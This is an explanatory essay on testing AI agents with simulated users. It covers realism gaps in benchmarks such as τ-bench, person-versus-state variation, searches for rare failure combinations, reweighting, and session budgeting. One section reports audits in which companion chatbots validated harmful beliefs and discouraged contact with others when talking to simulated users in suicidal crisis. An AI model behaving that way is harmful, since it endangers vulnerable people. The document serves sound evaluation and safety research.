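Unrealistic simulated users matter most when they change a test's results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. They compared these people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

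When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. It was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and expressed uncertainty twice as often. Simulators also tended to volunteer information. A simulated customer might open with a name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person would just ask for help with a return.

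The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as much as 77.8%. An agent looks more capable than it is when it rarely has to ask for missing details such as an order number. But the people in the study were paid to act out written instructions, and a customer whose own flight has been cancelled may be even harder to help.

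Zhou and colleagues combine their results into an index of realism, but it can't detect missing variation. For each behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 × the smaller rate ÷ (simulated rate + human rate)

GPT-4o therefore scores about 48 for politeness and 7 for short turns. A simulator whose customers were each polite in 15.3% of their turns would score 100, even if real customers ranged from never polite to always polite. The study has only three human conversations per task and roughly one per person, so it can't show how much any individual varies either.

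*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of user simulator alone can change an agent's score considerably. On τ-bench's shopping tasks, GPT-4o as the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

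Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom completed four tasks from a set of 18. To get a range of difficulty, the researchers had run every task five times with a simulated customer, then chosen three tasks with no successes, three with one, and so on up to five. This selection set the agent's success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%. The agent did better with people than with simulated customers on the hardest tasks (30.8% against 0%) and worse on moderately difficult tasks (39.0% against 60%).

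Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, which would make its measured success rate 0%. Rerunning the simulator on the 18 chosen tasks would remove this effect.

The differences between groups of people are more informative, because all groups drew on the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The 50% success rate with simulated users is therefore about right for the Standard American English speakers but far too high for the African American Vernacular English speakers. Among people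 aged 18–34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Conversations with people and with simulated users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. A company that wants its assistant to tolerate human mistakes most needs to see these user-caused failures, and simulated users that follow their instructions precisely will produce fewer of them.

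### How well people repeat their own answers

Matching a particular person is harder than matching a population, because people don't always give the same answer when asked again. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues account for this by dividing the share of a person's answers that a simulation matches by the share that the person repeats later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and a simulation matches 60% of the original ones, the simulation scores 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75.

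A simulation can exceed this standard, although it is often treated as a ceiling. For example, suppose a person's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on their mood, and they say yes on 70% of occasions. Two of that person's answers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A simulation that always says yes agrees with the person 70% of the time, so it scores 0.70 ÷ 0.58, or 1.21. A realistic simulation that also says yes on 70% of occasions would score only 1. The rigid simulation scores higher because it has no within-person variation. Testers should therefore question the simulated person twice as well, and check that it repeats itself about as often as the real one does.

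*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a related standard. In this study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models side by side, on four subjects in turn, and ranked the models each time. GPT-4o then played each person, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and preferences for an earlier study.

The participants had also rated each model from 0 to 100, so Kirk and colleagues could check whether each person's ratings put the models in the same order as that person's ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. To calculate it, they took the number of pairs of models that were in the same order in both, subtracted the number in opposite orders, then divided the result by six, the total number of pairs.

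| Compared with the person's ranking | Kendall's τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| A simulated user who read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| A simulated user who held new conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Guessing | 0 | 25% |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.57 means that about 79% of pairs are in the same order, while 0.11 means about 56%, hardly better than chance. People gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting, about the same conversations, and were not retested later. Their consistency over several weeks would probably be lower, and the simulated users would come closer to it.

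The simulation was much better at overall results. When simulated users held new conversations, the resulting estimates of the four models' popularity correlated at 0.98 with those from people and ranked the models in the same order. Individual errors partly cancelled out because Kirk and colleagues randomised the order in which the models appeared. These simulated users chose the first model shown as the best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%, while people's choices were spread much more evenly. If one model had always appeared first, this bias would have distorted the overall ranking too.

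### Too alike or too different?

Simulated users become too similar to one another in OmniBehavior, but fixed personas seem to differ too much in Harry and Feng's experiments with Reddit users. In those experiments, differences between people made up 80–91% of the simulated variance and about 1% of the real variance. The results are compatible because the two studies gave their simulators different information and tasks.

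| | OmniBehavior | Harry and Feng's fixed personas |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knew about the person | A profile and a long record of past actions | Scores for values, motivation and attitudes to risk |
| What changed between occasions | The video, product or conversation | Nothing, or only the name of the subreddit |
| What the model had to do | Predict the person's actions | Rate its own personality |
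| Where the real figures came from | Rates averaged over many actions | Single posts, scored with a lot of noise |

A model that rates its own personality can work out the answer from its persona, much as some of the personas in *Persona Generators* could look up their own scores. The ICC is high because the model gives nearly the same answer every time for one persona and a different answer for another. A model that predicts actions has to respond to a new scene each time. If the scene and the model's general bias toward positive actions affect its predictions more than the information about the person does, it will predict similar actions for different people and the ICC will be low.

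The figures for real people differ just as much between the two studies, because averaging makes people in OmniBehavior look consistent and noise makes people in Harry and Feng's study look erratic.

The same simulated users can have both problems, describing themselves in distinctive terms while behaving much like one another. PRISM-X provides some evidence of this. On a ten-point scale for repeating details from their profiles, simulated users averaged 3.6 and real people 1.4. Yet Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users' conversations were much more alike in meaning than real people's. The difference was greatest for conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most. Simulated users often chose general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while only real people raised some of the more sensitive subjects, such as abortion and the war between Israel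 and the Palestinians.

Each simulated user's conversations on different subjects were also more alike than a real person's. Both kinds of variation were therefore too small, which might not have shown up in the ICC alone. All four conversations took place in one sitting, so the results cover how people change between subjects rather than from day to day.

In OmniBehavior, Chen and colleagues also measured how much a user's interests changed from one day to the next, using a different set of simulated people. The score runs from 0 if the interests were identical to 1 if they had nothing in common. Real users averaged 0.63, while the invented characters in LoCoMo, a collection of synthetic conversations, averaged 0.17. Part of this gap may arise because the real users were watching videos and the characters were chatting with a friend. Still, it suggests that invented characters can change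 too little over time, which is a different problem from simulators that predict actions making people too alike.

### When a fixed trait changes

Simulated users can also change in ways that real people can't. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model infers from the conversation whatever its persona leaves out. They imagine a simulated 30-year-old man who tries two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model starts to play a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, so the model plays someone less active. If the simulated man prefers the general coach, testers can't tell whether that coach is better or the man has become easier to please.

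Testers can detect such changes by asking about traits that a conversation can't alter, such as race or citizenship. Lin and colleagues simulated two versions of the same interaction, for example with an agent that praised a book and one that criticised it. For most models, they ran 100 personas through each version 30 times, then asked about these traits in a separate branch of each conversation. To measure the change, they compared the share of users giving each answer in the two versions, added up the absolute differences and halved the total. If 60% of the simulated users say they belong to a political party after one version and 40% after the other, the change is 0.2.

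The answers changed substantially for most models, both in surveys and in conversations about books and films. But some change is inevitable with so few trials. For a yes-or-no trait that is evenly split, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 between two sets of 30 answers. Testers can estimate this baseline by running the same version of the agent twice.

Adding details to the persona often reduced the change. Facts related to the task usually helped, but generic ones, such as region, income, education and marital status, made the problem worse for several models in the survey experiment. A company comparing two assistants that answer questions about medicines might therefore specify how much a persona already knows about medicines before adding its marital status. The persona should have the same details in both versions of the test. If it knows more about medicines when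 it uses one of the assistants, the test will compare two different users rather than one user's responses to two assistants.

### Remedies and what they gain

Combining two simulators is the simplest remedy. Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, which reduced the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226 and closed only about 9% of the gap between the better simulator and real users. But mixing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the open model gemma-4-31B raised the divergence to 0.346, from 0.297 for gemma alone.

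If testers pick a model separately for each conversation, Gemini might play Amira on Monday and GPT-5.4 might play her on Tuesday. The difference between the two models would then look like a change in Amira. Testers can avoid this by using the same model for a persona in every conversation. Differences between models then add to the differences between people instead.

Training a model specifically to play users has had mixed results. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, two small trained simulators performed about as well as much larger models. HumanLM-opinion almost equalled the best divergence on coding, and UserLM-8b had the best divergence on writing, but UserLM-8b had trained on WildChat, which also supplied the test conversations. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same two simulators on τ-bench, the simulators scored 46.9 and 62.0 on the index of realism, compared with 76.0 for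 the best general-purpose model and 92.7 for people. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator trained on one kind of conversation needs a new check before it plays users in another.

Better descriptions of users seem more promising. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) kept the simulator the same and trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to describe the user. During training, the model described a user from a real conversation, and a simulator acted out the description. A judge then compared the result with the real conversation and explained what the description had missed. The model revised its description and learned to write the improved version on the first attempt.

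| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original user, from 1 to 10 | 3.41 | 4.95 |
| Divergence from real behaviour (lower is better) | 0.315 | 0.273 |
| Matching two conversations by the same person (25% by guessing) | 38.8% | 51.0% |

Descriptions by GPT-5.5, a much larger model, reached a similarity of only 3.90. The divergences aren't comparable with those in the earlier study, because this study spread only 700 conversations over 500 groups. With so few conversations per group, chance alone could produce a divergence of about 0.2, so the drop from 0.315 to 0.273 may close more of the real gap than it appears to.

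This study also gives an idea of how much a description of someone's behaviour reflects the person rather than the occasion. For 147 people with at least two conversations, the simulator attempted the same task with a description of a stranger's behaviour, of the person's behaviour in another conversation, or of their behaviour in the conversation it was trying to reproduce. The description from another conversation worked only modestly better than the stranger's, and much worse than the one from the conversation being reproduced. The first gain comes from what stays the same in a person, and the second from their state and situation on the day, along with any details of the conversation that slipped into the description. A persona written from one conversation may therefore present a passing mood as a lasting trait.

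Telling a simulator to behave more like a person is easy but unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with a persona prompt based on their findings, some behaviours became more realistic, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with narrower instructions, such as limiting politeness. These brought agents' scores with the simulator closer to their scores with real people from some of the groups it had represented worst.

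### Testing the check itself

A simulator can pass a check because the check is weak. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten defects into simulated users, which included pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early, accepting broken work and favouring one agent. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten. None detected users who favoured one agent, and their combined scores were higher for users who accepted broken work.

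The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten, but they had designed both the defects and the measures, and they counted a defect as detected if any one measure fell reliably. Some falls were tiny. When simulated users revealed all their requirements at the start, the best measure for individual conversations scored the normal version higher than the defective one only 53% of the time. Such a measure can reveal a defect across hundreds of conversations but is almost useless for deciding whether to keep a particular conversation.

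Two defects can also hide each other. The normal simulated users talked longer than real ones, so making them stop too early brought their conversations closer to the real length and raised some realism scores.

None of the ten defects removed within-person variation, and this study could hardly have tested for that loss, since its 351 real sessions came from 348 people. A company could add the missing tests itself by running one simulation in which every user has the same persona, which reduces between-person variation, and another in which every persona is permanently rested, which reduces within-person variation. If its check misses either loss, the company needs a better check.

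### An acceptance checklist

The company needs some real users for comparison, but not thousands. With 50 people observed on four occasions each and a true ICC of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to reject a simulator with an ICC of 0.9, though not one with an ICC of 0.6. The company should set the acceptable margins before it sees the results, and accept the simulator if:

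1. Real and simulated users did the same tasks with the same assistant on equally many occasions, and the same tools scored both.
2. The averages match for behaviours that affect the assistant's work, such as message length, how much users reveal at the start and how often they complain.
3. Between-person variance and within-person variance each match the real figure, as does the ICC.
4. Changing a persona's state alters its behaviour about as much as in real people, and by different amounts in different personas.
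5. Simulated users repeat their own answers about as often as real people do, neither much less nor much more.
6. Fixed traits change no more between two versions of the assistant than between two runs of the same version.
7. The check detects defects that the company has planted, including identical personas and states that never change.
8. People who try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks give the assistant a similar success rate, and rank competing versions in the same order.

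The human conversations used for this check must be separate from those used to improve the simulator. Otherwise, the simulator may pass because its developers adjusted it to fit these particular people.

A simulator that fails part of the checklist may still be suitable for a narrower claim. If it fails only on the two variances, the company could use it to compare the average quality of two versions, provided that people rank the versions in the same order as the simulated users do. The company could not use it to claim that nobody gets consistently bad service, because the simulation may leave out the users most likely to get it.

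## Looking for rare combinations of person and state

Some failures occur only when an unusual user is in an unusual state. Suppose 2% of the medicine company's users take ten or more medicines, and these users are exhausted in 3% of their conversations. If everyone uses the assistant equally often, the combination makes up 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%, of conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 55% chance (0.9994¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. The company needs a sample of about 5,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

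Even then, the assistant might do well in the one such conversation that the sample includes. If it fails in 40% of these conversations, the failures make up 0.024% of all conversations, and the company needs a random sample of about 12,500 for a 95% chance of seeing one. But if users have a million conversations a month, about 240 will fail this way.

With simulated users, the company can create the combination instead of waiting for it. But it doesn't know in advance which combination to create.

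### Three ways to search

Suppose the company describes its users on six dimensions with three levels each. Three describe the person (number of medicines, reading skill and willingness to admit confusion) and three describe the person's current state (tiredness, anxiety and hurry).

The simplest method is to run each of the 729 possible profiles once. Exhaustion and ten or more medicines occur together in 81 of them, so the company can expect about 32 failures from that pair. It doesn't need repeat runs to find the problem, because the 81 profiles share the pair and differ only on the other four dimensions, but it would need them to judge any single profile.

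When there are too many dimensions for a full cross, the company can cover every pair of levels instead. Each profile with six dimensions contains 15 pairs, so 12 well-chosen profiles can cover all 135 possible pairs. Exhaustion and ten or more medicines will then occur together in at least one profile. Suppose the company runs each profile six times, for 72 conversations in total. If that pair fails in 40% of conversations, the company has at least a 95% chance (1 − 0.6⁶) of seeing it fail.

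Covering pairs may not reveal a problem that needs three things at once. Any three dimensions have 27 combinations of levels, and 12 profiles can include at most 12 of them. Suppose the assistant fails in 60% of conversations with exhausted users who take ten or more medicines and also read poorly. It fails in 10% when only two of these conditions are present, and in 2% otherwise. An adaptive search, which spends more runs near the failures it has already found, could look for the problem like this:

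1. Run the 12 profiles ten times each (120 conversations). If none of them has all three conditions, at least three have two of them, and there is a 96% chance that one or more of those will fail at least once.
2. Take every profile that failed, probably about four, and change one dimension at a time. Each has 12 neighbours, and running each neighbour five times takes about 240 conversations. A profile with two of the conditions has a neighbour with all three.
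3. Run the five worst profiles another 20 times each (100 conversations), because some will have looked bad by chance.

| Method | Conversations with six dimensions | With ten dimensions | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 12,500 | 12,500 | Anything rare |
| Full cross | 729 | 59,049 | Failures that are unlikely even in the worst profile |
| All pairs, six runs each | 72 | 84 | Failures that need three or more conditions |
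| Adaptive search | about 460 | about 640 | Failures with no warning signs in similar profiles |

Adaptive search depends on failures becoming more common as the search gets closer to the rare combination. If the assistant failed 2% of the time with users who met two of the conditions, the same rate as with anyone else, the first round would not show where to look next. With six dimensions, the full cross takes only about 60% more testing and doesn't depend on this pattern, so it is probably the better choice.

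A search can also adapt the program that writes the personas, as in Paglieri and colleagues' *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026). Each version of their program generates simulated customers for five tasks. The number of customers per task rises from five to ten during the search, so scoring one version takes 25 to 50 conversations. The limit of 70 rounds allows roughly 1,750 to 3,500 conversations, not counting validation. The score measures how closely the customers resemble real people and how much of the real range they cover. It doesn't count the failures they cause, so a company looking for failures would have to add them to the score.

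Testers can also search within a conversation. Agarwal and colleagues save a simulation at each step the task requires, then run eight independent continuations from that point. At the weakest point they found, only three of the eight (37.5%) succeeded, even without any interference, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The method shows where to run more conversations, but eight runs are too few to measure the risk.

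### Making simulated users more difficult

Several experiments have changed simulated users' traits or states and measured the effect on the AI system. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as impatience, scepticism and incoherence. They strengthened a trait by pushing the model further in that direction while it played a customer. Agents' performance on customer-service tasks fell by 2% to 30% on average, depending on the model. The researchers call these characteristics traits, but an agent that talks to someone only once can't tell an impatient person from a patient one in a hurry. The experiment therefore shows how impatient behaviour affects an agent, but it doesn't separate differences between people from changes within one person.

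In *ECom-Bench*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied both person and state, simulating shoppers with all eight combinations of mood (calm or angry), patience (high or low) and writing style (clear or vague). Anger is a state, a vague style is more like a trait, and patience could be either. They tested GPT-4o as the agent on 20 tasks, which they chose because the persona made a difference to them.

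| Emotion | Patience | Style | Success rate | Tasks solved in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | High | Clear | 58.3% | 30% |
| Angry | High | Clear | 55.0% | 30% |
| Calm | Low | Clear | 48.1% | 20% |
| Calm | High | Vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry | Low | Clear | 46.6% | 25% |
| Angry | High | Vague | 45.0% | 30% |
| Calm | Low | Vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry | Low | Vague | 40.0% | 10% |

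On average, vagueness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, impatience by 6 and anger by 2. With only 20 tasks, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. In the last column, each task counts for 5 percentage points, so the lowest figure, 10%, represents two tasks.

The same results show how covering pairs would have worked. Four of the eight shoppers cover every pair of traits: calm, patient and clear; angry, impatient and clear; angry, patient and vague; and calm, impatient and vague. A company that tested only these four would have missed the worst shopper, who was angry, impatient and vague. But if it had estimated the separate effects of anger, impatience and vagueness from those four and added them up, it would have predicted a success rate of about 39% for the missing shopper, close to the actual 40%. It could have tested that combination next. The prediction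 works here because the three effects roughly add up, and it would fail if the combination were much worse than their sum.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tests whether difficult simulated users also help in training. Its personas mix lasting traits, such as an elder's forgetfulness, with temporary states, such as a commuter's distraction. The researchers trained one agent on conversations with ordinary simulated customers and another on a mixture that included the new personas. When both agents faced He and colleagues' difficult customers, the second did 17% better in relative terms on shopping tasks and 8% better on shopping and airline tasks combined.

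The researchers then had 36 people hold 239 chats with the two agents. The second agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the first 29.5%. This difference of 7 percentage points, which the paper describes as a 23% improvement, is not much larger than its standard error of 6 points, with about 120 chats per agent. The fall in unwanted actions, from 18.6% to 10.2%, is somewhat stronger evidence that practising with difficult simulated users helps with real ones.

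### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Tests with simulated users in distress give clearer evidence about combinations of person and state, because they use larger crossed designs. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated six personas, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, at two stages of a suicidal crisis (having suicidal thoughts and planning suicide). At each stage, each persona had ten conversations with each of eight chatbot set-ups, for a total of 960. A language model then counted harmful behaviours by the chatbot, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people.

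| Chatbot | Harmful behaviours per conversation, suicidal thoughts | The same, planning |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Replika did better than Grok 4.3 at the first stage and worse at the second, so testing only one stage would have given the wrong ranking for the other. GPT-5.5 improved when the danger became explicit, while the other four got worse. Liao and colleagues warn that the judging model may detect harm more readily when the crisis is explicit. That could exaggerate the other four's increases, but it would not explain why GPT-5.5's count fell.

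The effect of the stage also depended on the person. The companion apps (Replika and three Character.AI characters) averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation overall, but 29.2 with the elderly widow when she was planning suicide. With the young woman, they behaved less harmfully at the planning stage than at the earlier one. The 29.2 is probably somewhat too high because it is the worst result from a large grid, but it comes from 40 conversations across Replika and the three characters.

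In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined each of five psychological vulnerabilities with each of six intents (what the user wanted from the conversation). The vulnerabilities included depression, psychosis and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and the intents included reassurance and help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations. The intent can change from one conversation to the next, while the vulnerability mostly describes the person, though mania and psychosis often come in episodes.

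The published test statistics imply that nearly half of the variation among the 30 profiles came from the vulnerability, about 15% from the intent, and nearly 40% from the particular pairing of the two. For example, users with OCD generally drew the least concerning responses, except when they sought emotional dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. A company that tested each vulnerability with only one intent would have missed these exceptions.

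This test also searched adaptively within each conversation. The model playing the user planned its messages to draw out a failure and stopped once it judged it had succeeded, or after ten turns. The results therefore show what can go wrong with a persistent user but don't measure how often it does. The chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

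### When the assistant becomes unreliable

A user who copes well with a reliable assistant may do badly when it starts making mistakes. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) proposes a test with real people in which testers deliberately lower the quality of the AI's advice, then measure how far each person's performance falls and whether it recovers. Liu asks testers to report six things, illustrated here with the medicines assistant.

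| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The human task to protect | Choosing the right dose |
| Baseline | The user's accuracy on similar questions, without help or before the advice gets worse |
| Challenge | The assistant's accuracy drops from 98% to 70% after 20 questions |
| Period observed | The next 20 questions, in blocks of five |
| Process measures | How often users accept an answer, and how confident they are |
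| Results in normal conditions | The user's accuracy when the assistant is right |

The main score, functional resilience, is 1 minus the average shortfall from the baseline, as a proportion of the baseline. Liu calculated it from an earlier chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 trials. Players chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change. The rate fell to 20.8% in the next five trials and rose to 32.8% in the five after that. These shortfalls are 70% and 53% of the baseline, which average 61.5%, so functional resilience is 0.385.

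Part of this loss came from the absence of good advice, which the baseline included. Testers can measure the harm from bad advice more directly by having people answer before and after seeing it. On five cases where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0% in a study of art judgements and from 51.0% to 43.9% in a study of skin conditions, whose participants had an average of 15.5 years of dermatology experience.

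Ignoring the AI altogether would protect users from bad advice, so Liu also wants results from normal conditions. In the art study, people who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). A tutorial on logical reasoning made participants who had misjudged their own performance more realistic about it, but it did not make those who took it noticeably better at resisting wrong advice.

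All this evidence comes from reanalysing five earlier studies with 1,074 participants in total. These analyses vary the AI's reliability and compare people with their own baselines, but they do not vary the person's state. Someone who notices bad advice when rested may accept it when exhausted. The medicine company could test this by giving the same users the same drop in quality when they are rested and when they are exhausted, with new questions each time.

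### Users who do not exist

The main objection to searching for failures is that the search may produce users unlike any real person. A language model told to make an assistant fail might invent someone who contradicts every previous message, and the company could spend months fixing a problem no customer will have.

One check is to measure how close each simulated user is to the nearest real one. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* summarises conversations with 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user objects. It then scores a group of simulated users as

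coverage = 1 − (average distance from real users to the nearest simulated one + average distance from simulated users to the nearest real one) ÷ (2 × average distance between real users)

with a minimum of 0. The first distance is large if the simulation leaves out some real users, and the other is large if it includes users unlike any real ones. Because both are averages, nine ordinary users can hide one absurd one, so a company should also look at each simulated user's own distance.

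However, this check can reject the people the search is meant to find. The customer-service tasks had only 495 real conversations for comparison. A combination that makes up 0.06% of conversations has a 74% chance of being absent from a collection that size, so a realistic simulation of it might be far from every real user in the collection. It is safer to check the parts of the combination. If the company's records include exhausted users, users with ten or more medicines and poor readers, and each pair of these also occurs, the company has little reason to rule out a user with all three.

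Human readers can judge whether a conversation sounds real. In a blind test, they judged the evolved customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for ordinary simulated customers. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges and called only 1% clearly artificial. But a convincing conversation doesn't show whether the same person would behave that way in that state, or how many such people there are.

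The company should also check that the simulated user shows every characteristic in the profile. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tested 20 set-ups on 2,460 tasks, found that all model families had trouble when a persona combined several attributes. A simulator might show the exhaustion but not the poor reading, and a success would then not be evidence that the system works for users with both.

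The strongest check is to reproduce the failure with real people who fit the profile. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compares 2,000 simulated conversations with studies of real users in situations where the AI's goals partly conflict with the user's. The simulations captured personality types fairly well but seemed to miss how strongly people react to the AI's behaviour. Human confirmation is therefore more important for a failure that depends on a user losing trust after a rude answer than for a failure caused by a missing detail. If the company can't safely put people in the state, as with a suicidal crisis, it can rerun the case with different wording and another simulator, and ask clinicians to review it.

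### Weighting the results back to real use

As with any coverage sample, the company has to reweight the results of a stress test to estimate average quality. It multiplies the failure rate for each kind of conversation by that kind's share of real use, then adds up the products. Suppose it runs 500 conversations of each of four kinds.

| Kind of conversation | Share of real use | Failures in 500 | Failure rate | Share × failure rate |
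|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten medicines, rested | 95.06% | 5 | 1% | 0.951% |
| Fewer than ten medicines, exhausted | 2.94% | 15 | 3% | 0.088% |
| Ten or more medicines, rested | 1.94% | 20 | 4% | 0.078% |
| Ten or more medicines, exhausted | 0.06% | 200 | 40% | 0.024% |

The assistant failed in 240 of the 2,000 test conversations, or 12%, but the weighted rate is 1.14%. Most of that figure depends on five failures with rested users who take few medicines. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would have measured average quality more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points instead of 0.42, but the stress test is much better for measuring the 40%.

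The calculation requires the share of conversations with each combination, which can't be worked out from separate figures for people and states. If 2% of conversations come from people with ten or more medicines, and users are exhausted in 3% of all conversations, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 2%. The 0.06% figure is correct only if people on many medicines are exhausted as often as everyone else, and they may well be more ill and sleep worse. If they are exhausted in 30% of their conversations, the weighted rate rises only from 1.14% to 1.33%, but the failure rate for these users nearly triples, from 5.1% to 14.8%. In a million conversations, failures from the combination rise from 240 to 2,400.

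The company can measure the overlap with fewer conversations by starting with the rare users. If it asks people who take ten or more medicines how tired they are, and finds exhaustion in 15 of 500 conversations, the share is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 4.9%. The interval would be wider if many of the conversations came from the same people. The company would need to sample about 25,000 conversations at random to get 500 with people who take that many medicines.

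A profile invented by an adaptive search may have no known frequency among real users. If the company sees no such user in 5,000 real conversations, it can conclude only that the share is probably below 0.06%, which is as common as the combination it was originally looking for. Weilnhammer and colleagues' conversations are even harder to weight, because the company would also need to know how often real users push a chatbot towards failure as persistently as the simulated users did.

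When the frequency is unknown, the company can work out how common the combination would have to be to matter. If it accepts at most one serious failure of this kind per 10,000 conversations, and the assistant fails in 40% of conversations where the combination occurs, then the combination can occur in at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.4, or 0.025%, of all conversations. People who know the users, such as pharmacists, may be able to say whether the combination is likely to be more common than that, even if they can't estimate its exact frequency.

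## Running the test and reading the results

The medicine company is ready to plan a full test of all four claims: average quality, quality for the worst-served people, quality in people's worst moments, and reliability for one person over many uses. It will use real people, chosen in their real proportions. A session fails if the assistant's advice omits or misstates anything on a checklist that a pharmacist wrote for the task. The assistant has no memory of earlier sessions. All figures for this test are invented.

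A diary study found that users are tired in about a third of their conversations, so the company holds a third of each person's sessions when that person reports being tired. For each session, it draws a task at random from a bank of 300. This separates the effect of the task from that of the user, as *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) recommends.

Before the first session, the company also writes down the result it will accept for each claim. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing such limits in advance. Otherwise, a company could choose limits that its results already meet.

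### How many sessions per user

Recruiting and screening a person costs $100, each session costs $10, and the budget is $16,000. Another session with the same person is cheaper than a first session with someone new, but it also adds less information. Let *B* be the between-person variance, *W* the within-person variance, *n* the number of users and *m* the number of sessions per user. Then

variance of the average failure rate = (*B* + *W* ÷ *m*) ÷ *n*

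total cost = *n* × (cost of a user + *m* × cost of a session)

For a fixed budget, the best *m* is the one that makes the product of these two quantities smallest. Multiplying them cancels *n* and leaves only two terms that depend on *m*. One is *m* × *B* × the cost of a session, which grows with *m*. The other is *W* × the cost of a user ÷ *m*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and solving for *m* gives

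best *m* = √((cost of a user ÷ cost of a session) × (1 − ICC) ÷ ICC)

The company expects an ICC of about 0.2 for failures, based on a pilot study. With a cost ratio of 10, the best number of observations per user is √(10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2) = √40, or about 6. The table shows what the same $16,000 would buy with other choices, if the true failure rate is 5%.

| Sessions per user | Users | Total sessions | Standard error of the failure rate |
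|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 145 | 1.81 points |
| 3 | 123 | 369 | 1.34 points |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 1.26 points |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 1.29 points |
| 20 | 53 | 1,060 | 1.47 points |

The biometric standard's ideal of one attempt per person is best only when cost doesn't matter. Here, it would give the least precise result in the table. Anything from three to ten sessions per person is nearly as good as six.

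Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, derive the same formula for household surveys, with neighbourhoods in place of users and interviews in place of sessions. They also find that precision changes little near the best number of interviews per neighbourhood. Surveys in Ethiopia and Haiti interviewed more than twice that number of women, yet their standard errors were only 9% and 11% larger than necessary.

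The cost ratio can be much lower with simulated users. If writing and checking a persona costs about as much as running one conversation, the ratio is 1 and the best number of sessions per persona is only two.

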